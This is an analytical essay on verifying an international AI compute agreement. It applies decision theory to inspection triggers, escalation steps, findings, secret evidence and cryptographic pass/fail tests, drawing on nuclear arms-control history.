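Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to inspect. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *F* the cost of inspecting a party that is complying, and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Suppose for now that inspectors always find a violation if there is one. The expected cost of inspecting is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of staying away is p × M. Inspecting is better when

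p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as a needless inspection, an inspection is justified when the probability of a violation is above 1/21, or about 5%. The suspected warehouses, at 71%, are far above that threshold.

Inspectors can fail, however. If they find a real violation with probability *s*, the rule becomes

p > F ÷ (F + s × M)

An inspection needs much stronger grounds when inspectors are unlikely to find anything. With the same costs, the threshold rises to 9% if they succeed half the time and to 33% if they succeed one time in ten.

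The rule also helps with the 200 declared sites described earlier, where the verifier received 24 false alarms a year and only about 3% of alarms were genuine. If the threshold for a visit is a 5% chance that the alarm is genuine, a single alarm does not justify one. After the second check, about 23% of the remaining alarms are genuine, which is above the threshold. The verifier would then send inspectors about three times a year, mostly to honest sites.

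#### Who sets the costs

The threshold is easy to calculate from *F* and *M*, but the two states would choose different values. The state requesting an inspection fears missing a violation and does not have to open its own data centers to inspectors, so it might set *F* at 1 and *M* at 100, for a threshold of 1%. The inspected state worries about its secrets and might set *F* at 1 and *M* at 4, for a threshold of 20%. They would then disagree about every case between 1% and 20%, even if they had the same evidence and assigned the same probabilities.

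Institutional rules can determine when an inspection happens without anyone putting a number on the harm of a wrong decision. When an inspection needs 30 votes, the effective threshold is that of the 30th most willing member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 31 of 41 members have to object to block an inspection, so a request can succeed with very little support. Penalties for abusive requests raise *F* for the requesting state, which makes it more careful but may also make it too timid. Under a quota, no one has to set a threshold, because each state uses its inspections on whatever worries it most.

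The parties to an AI agreement could at least negotiate how to weigh the harm of a missed violation against that of a needless inspection before either is under suspicion. Each would know that the same weighting applied to its own sites. The weighting should depend on the kind of violation, since missing a run slightly above the limit does less harm than missing one ten times larger.

### Steps short of an inspection

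A visit is only one response to unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues list five, in roughly increasing order of severity.

The verifier starts with a *request for clarification*. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle these requests, as similar commissions have done in arms control. A delivery note, for example, might resolve a request in a day.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier opens a *focused investigation* of the site, company or employees concerned. It uses its ordinary methods more intensively, for example by re-running more samples of the declared work or interviewing more staff. Doing this everywhere would be too expensive. The investigation also burdens the inspected party, which gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

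The next step is *more intrusive verification*. The parties could allow the automated tests, which might normally report only yes or no, to reveal more. They could also let people examine the declared work directly, starting with the company's own employees and, in the extreme case, going as far as letting the verifier read its code.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand a *precautionary pause*, in which the inspected party switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. The pause would stop any violation at declared sites but not at a hidden one. It would cost about $1 million a day for a site with 20,000 chips and $48 million a day for a company with a million chips, at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere.

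The last option is *partial penalties*, where the parties impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, when the evidence remains unclear. Baker and colleagues intend this to deter a state from building up a large violation through several small, ambiguous ones. It would also punish some innocent parties, so the states would have to accept that risk in advance.

The threshold rule shows why the order makes sense. In the table, a missed violation again costs 20, and the other inputs are invented.

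| Response | Cost if the party is complying | Chance of exposing or stopping a real violation | Probability of a violation that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.01 | 5% | 1% |
| Focused investigation | 0.1 | 30% | 1.6% |
| On-site inspection | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| Precautionary pause | 10 | 90% | 36% |

Each row compares one response with doing nothing. In practice, a smaller step also changes the probability before the next one, because a good explanation lowers it and an evasive one raises it. The main argument against escalating slowly is the time it takes. If each of the first three steps took three weeks, more than two-thirds of a 90-day run would be over before the verifier could ask for a pause.

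### Automatic, voted and quota triggers for data centers

Daley's proposed agreement between the United States and China would let a joint secretariat request access "when evidence suggests noncompliance". That leaves open who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

With an *automatic trigger*, an inspection follows whenever a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. For example, the parties might agree that inspectors will visit any declared site where more than 10% of the chip time remains unexplained after a second check. No state has to make an accusation, and the inspected state's allies can't block the visit. But a state would know exactly how much it could hide without triggering an inspection. If it left 9.9% of the chip time unexplained at five sites with 20,000 chips each, the hidden work would add up to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, as much as the 10,000-chip run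 calculated at the beginning. The agreement could close this gap by also setting a threshold for the total unexplained time across all sites. An automatic trigger also needs measurements that both sides accept, so it works much better for metered buildings than for warehouses known only through rumors.

A *voted trigger* lets states act on evidence that nobody could have written into a formula. If the agreement has only two parties, a vote between them gives each a veto. They would have to bring in other states, or follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. The accuser would also have to persuade outsiders, perhaps with intelligence it would prefer to keep secret, and some voters will depend on one of the two states for trade or protection.

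A *quota* lets each side make a fixed number of visits without giving a reason. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, is an encouraging precedent. It allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and both used them regularly until the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. Because the visits were routine, neither side had to make an accusation. However, they covered only declared bases, so inspectors could not search elsewhere for hidden missiles.

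A quota of 18 random visits among 200 declared sites would have only about a 2% chance of reaching a particular site during a 90-day run, so the verifier would have to use other evidence to choose sites. Dean's worry about hoarding visits would also apply, but the parties could reduce it by letting unused visits expire every quarter and by not counting visits that uncover a violation. They could also revive his ratio of one visit for every five unresolved alarms. A state that caused harmless alarms to confuse the verifier would then receive more visits.

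The three designs work best together. Automatic triggers suit declared sites, which have the meters and records. A small quota of inspections suits suspected hidden sites, because a state could act on an insider's tip without exposing the source. A vote could then decide on visits beyond the quota and on anything as disruptive as a pause.

### What inspectors could still find

An underground nuclear explosion leaves broken rock, aftershocks and radioactive gas, some of which inspectors could still detect weeks later. Evidence of AI training can be removed much faster. An operator can stop a training run in seconds and make an encrypted disk unreadable by deleting its key, and somebody could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. Either six days' or 12 hours' warning would be ample time for any of this.

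The hardware at a hidden site is much harder to remove. Ten thousand chips fill about 1,250 servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, with power and cooling equipment for roughly 12 megawatts. If the agreement requires states to report every large data center, inspectors can establish a violation by finding an unreported one, whatever it was computing. But if the state divided the chips among 20 buildings, each would hold about 63 servers, which a few trucks could take away overnight. Satellites might detect the trucks, and inspectors might find an empty room with far more electrical capacity than a warehouse needs.

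Chips are supposed to be at a declared site, so an inspection there depends almost entirely on records made before anyone requested it. If network taps have already sent hashes of the data to the verifier, the verifier can prove the data existed even if the inspected party deletes it. The agreement can treat missing data as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing what a large model processes for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. That estimate does not cover all the traffic between chips in a training cluster, which is much larger.

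Inspectors could also check the meters and taps for tampering, and question technicians before managers had time to agree on a story. A forbidden training run hidden inside a declared one would be the hardest violation to find this way. To detect it, inspectors would need saved copies of the model from different stages of training to re-run the steps between them.

The agreement should require the inspected party to preserve all records and equipment from the moment it learns of a request. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for physical evidence. No later than 12 hours after inspectors arrive in the country, the accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. For a data center, the duty would have to start earlier, and it would work best if the verifier already controlled the taps.

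Good records also lower the probability of a violation needed to justify a visit. Suppose inspectors would find an existing violation at a declared site 70% of the time with preserved records and 10% of the time without them. If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, the verifier could justify a visit at a probability of about 7% with the records, but would need 33% without them.

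## Who declares a violation, and what they may see

Even after an inspection, somebody has to decide whether a state has broken the agreement. This formal decision, called a *finding*, requires more than a probability. Two governments could both accept a 71% chance that the suspected warehouses contain a hidden site, yet one might declare a violation while the other asked for more evidence.

The threshold rule for inspections also applies to findings, but the threshold now depends on how bad it is to wrongly declare a violation compared with leaving a real one undeclared. If a wrong declaration is nine times as bad as a missing one, the threshold is 90%. The warehouses would then justify an inspection but not a finding, unless the inspectors found evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4.

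Political interests also affect findings. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's board called this a serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. The agency's Director General reported in November 2003 that Iran had breached its obligations, but the board waited until September 2005 to make a formal finding, while three European governments negotiated with Iran. Both countries had already admitted much of what the agency reported.

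### Three ways to reach a finding

Under the test-ban treaty, a secretariat supplies the data and the member states decide whether a violation occurred. When the United States accused China of a secret test in February 2026, the head of the secretariat reported what the monitoring network had detected and did not rule on the accusation. Staff therefore don't have to accuse the governments they work for, but each member state can reach a different conclusion.

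In the IAEA, the Director General reports to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether a state is in non-compliance and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. A board gives other states a single answer to act on, though its members still vote as representatives of their governments. In June 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favor, and Russia and China voted against.

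Panda and McKeon complain that AI researchers often confuse the IAEA's work with arms control between rivals, in which each party judges whether the other is complying. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked this way. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), each side watched the other with its own satellites and other national technical means, and the two could raise questions in a joint commission.

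A joint commission can discuss a dispute but has no power to settle it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States said the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Both sides agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose, as two states might about a data center. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989.

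The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side made accusations that the treaty's commission could not resolve. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise concerns early, and privately where possible, because states become less willing to change their positions once a dispute is public. That is sensible, but private talks also give a cheater time. For a 90-day training run, an agreement would need to limit private talks to perhaps two weeks.

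#### Evidence that only one party holds

The three arrangements treat secret evidence differently.

| Arrangement | Secret intelligence | An insider's name |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban model: member states judge | A state can use it for its own judgment but may have to reveal it to persuade others | The secretariat does not need it |
| Nuclear agency's model: a board judges | The agency can receive it in confidence, but the accused state may be unable to answer it | The agency may know it and must keep it from the board |
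| Bilateral treaty: each party judges | A party need not share it, but outsiders then see only an accusation | A rival government knows it, so the accused state may call the report espionage |

Both problems with secret intelligence have occurred. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that suggested work on nuclear weapons, but lacked permission to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it did not have. In the INF dispute, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, but held back details to protect its sources. It did not describe the tests publicly until late 2018, shortly before its NATO allies formally backed the accusation.

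Informants' names need stricter protection than satellite images, because a leak could send an engineer to prison. A joint secretariat would employ people from both states, so a small separate office without staff from the inspected party should keep the names. The office could tell the two governments what kind of access an informant had and whether other evidence confirmed the report. Even this information could identify the informant if only three people had the same access.

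For the example agreement, the test-ban model seems the best starting point. Daley imagines a secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, that compares records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. The parties would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Each state could then add its own intelligence and judge for itself. Nobody could issue a binding finding, but an agreement between two rivals has no neutral majority to issue one anyway.

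The two governments would have few current examples to work from. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice.

### Adequate verification or near certainty

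Supporters of arms control usually ask for *adequate* verification, which means detecting a significant violation in time to respond. In a well-known 1988 version of this standard, the US negotiator Paul Nitze said the response should come early enough to deny the other side the benefit of cheating. Critics have often demanded something closer to certainty that every violation will be detected.

The adequate standard depends as much on speed as on detection:

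time until the alarm + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

Suppose a monthly check catches a 90-day run on day 30. If the request for clarification, the investigation and the inspection take three weeks each, the verifier can demand a pause on day 93, three days after the run has finished. If each step takes one week, the verifier can demand it on day 51. Daley says that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning".

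Technical evidence cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Daley draws on arms control historian Nancy Gallagher's study of the politics of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban stressed the assumptions under which a large underground cavity would hide an explosion most easily. Supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for acceptable risk followed from the science. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where some objections will expose real defects and others will serve mainly to block a deal.

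Panda and McKeon's warning against worst-case thinking is also a reason not to demand near certainty. They note that American planners never fully stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and that uncertainty about a rival's abilities can lead a government to make damaging choices. Under the example agreement, a government that took every unexplained meter reading as a sign of a hidden run might start a secret run of its own.

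The usual reply is that AI differs from missiles because a lead might become decisive before anyone could respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a proposal for rivals to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance in AI. The proposal's backers fear that the United States or China could gain irreversible dominance. Sabotage could prevent this only if each state could see the other's progress in time. Scher and colleagues go further, saying that no one can be allowed to create superintelligence even once (they mean AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks).

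If they are right about the stakes, the inspection threshold becomes very low. When a missed violation is 10,000 times as bad as a needless inspection, and inspectors always find what is there, a 0.01% chance of a violation justifies an inspection. In the earlier example with 50 equally suitable places for a hidden site, each had a 0.04% chance before anyone looked at the evidence. The verifier could therefore demand to inspect all 50 without any evidence, which no government is likely to accept.

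How much certainty a state needs also depends on what it gives up by complying. The example agreement lets each state train a model of any size, so a state that complies can still compete. If its rival cheats, it loses the warning that a declaration would have given. Under a cap on training, a state that complies also stops competing, so an undetected violation could leave it far behind. Demanding near certainty is therefore much more reasonable for a cap than for a duty to declare.

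Daley's argument implies that, under either kind of agreement, a state that expects a durable and decisive lead has little reason to warn its rival, however good the verification is. He assumes that both states want to avoid surprises, and says that verification cannot create this interest.

### When access reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different explanation for why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary, the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying may also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. CNAS (2022) also lists this conflict among the obstacles to arms control. The conflict is worst when a state cannot verify compliance from outside and needs access to places where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

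Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognize, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who visit it may also see trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are big industrial sites, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and the military. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the state can bring more chips into use and where its bottlenecks are.

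Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Suppose we could measure access on a scale from 0 to 10. The suspicious state needs at least 6 to feel assured, and the inspected state will allow at most 4, so they cannot agree. Better analysis might let the suspicious state manage with 3, which would make a deal possible. But the same analysis could extract more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state might lower its limit to 2.

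Even routine compliance data can reveal sensitive information. A series of chip reports might show how often a company runs experiments, and a pattern of failures might show how reliable its equipment is. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data the verifier has stored. If it restricts the data, its compliance will be more in doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access, which renews the inspected state's fear of spying.

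Daley plausibly describes how negotiations might fail, but does not measure how strong any of these effects would be. Better analysis of satellite images, for example, may reduce the need for access without giving the verifier any new data from inside. The conflict also eased during the Cold War, when the INF Treaty of 1987 let inspectors into missile bases after years of treaties that relied on national technical means alone.

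Daley suggests two ways to slow the cycle. One is *filterability*, meaning the system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The other is to test claims about evasion jointly, using threats the parties have agreed on in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. New demands for access would then have to rest on tested evidence. Daley cites the international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the test-ban system. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of development and testing.

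### Tests that release only a pass or a fail

Cryptography addresses the secrecy problem more directly. Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and the right data. The other party sees only the result. Under the example agreement, a program could compare a site's work records with its declaration and release only "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues propose running such checks in a data center that both sides have verified. Confidential computing could also help, if both states trusted the chips.

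Arms control has used narrow checks before. *If you can't trust then verify* (2026) gives the example of American inspectors who X-rayed containers outside a Russian missile factory. They could check for banned missiles without walking through the factory.

However, a bare verdict is hard to combine with other evidence. The earlier trial of compute accounting had an 80% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, so a "fail" has a likelihood ratio of 16. The ratio is the same whether 11% or 40% of the chip time is unexplained, although 40% is much more suspicious. The verifier also cannot tell whether two failed tests share a cause, such as one wrong entry in the declaration, so it does not know whether it can multiply their ratios.

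Asking more questions recovers some detail but also releases more of the secret. If the verifier may ask whether the unexplained share is above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and so on, ten answers will reveal the share to within about 0.1 percentage points. The parties would need to agree on the thresholds and limit the number of questions. They could also have the program combine results from many sites before releasing anything, which would catch a state that stayed just below the limit at each site.

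It is also difficult to convince third parties of a violation. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and other governments could judge for themselves. But a "fail" persuades only those who trust the program, the hardware and the records. Even a full transcript of some cryptographic proofs doesn't convince outsiders. In an *interactive* zero-knowledge proof, the verifier sends random challenges and the other party answers them, but the verifier could have invented the whole exchange. A *non-interactive* proof avoids this problem because anyone can check it later.

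A state that fails a test may also blame a software error. The agreement could then require it to reveal somewhat more, first to a small panel and later to other governments. This would protect the secrets of most honest sites, since most would pass. Daley's broader objection would remain, because governments cannot use a proof to decide how much risk to accept or whom to trust to judge unclear evidence.

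These tools are also not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check compliance by other means, such as inspectors and satellites. Human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, so the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe would be sharpest in the first years of an agreement.

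### Who would govern the strictest proposal

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the 90-day run calculated earlier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site.

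An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. The United States and China would also keep their own means of checking each other, which the agreement would support.

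This design combines the three models. Against a smaller country, the council could act much like the IAEA's board. But if the United States and China are its only members and one accuses the other, a vote would end in a tie. Each would then have to judge for itself, as in a bilateral treaty. The draft includes a process for resolving disputes, meant to prevent unnecessary action against a suspected state. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project.

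#### How governments could abuse these powers

A state could use verification as a cover for spying. UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection program to listen to Iraqi military communications. An inspected party with this case in mind might refuse equipment it could not examine itself.

Governments could also use these powers against their own people. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would centralize AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers, all of which could help an authoritarian government. Their draft restricts research as well as training, and they estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A list of those people, with their jobs and employers, would be useful to a secret police force or a foreign recruiter.

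They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. This argument assumes that superintelligence is a real prospect, and it justifies strong powers only to the extent that they would prevent anyone from building one. It supports the example agreement much less, because that agreement would not stop anyone from doing so. They also point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts some nuclear research. These precedents suggest that such powers are feasible, but they do not show that governments will use them well.

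Scher and colleagues suggest three safeguards, which are shared control among several states, narrow legal powers and transparency. The example agreement could apply these fairly easily because it does not restrict research. The verifier could keep lists of chips and sites without keeping a general list of researchers. It could delete raw data after a fixed period, although this would conflict with the need to keep old records for late reports. Cankaya's network taps would ease this conflict because they leave the data with the inspected party and give the verifier only hashes. Each government could also make it a crime to use verification records for any other purpose, and an independent auditor could check every request for access.
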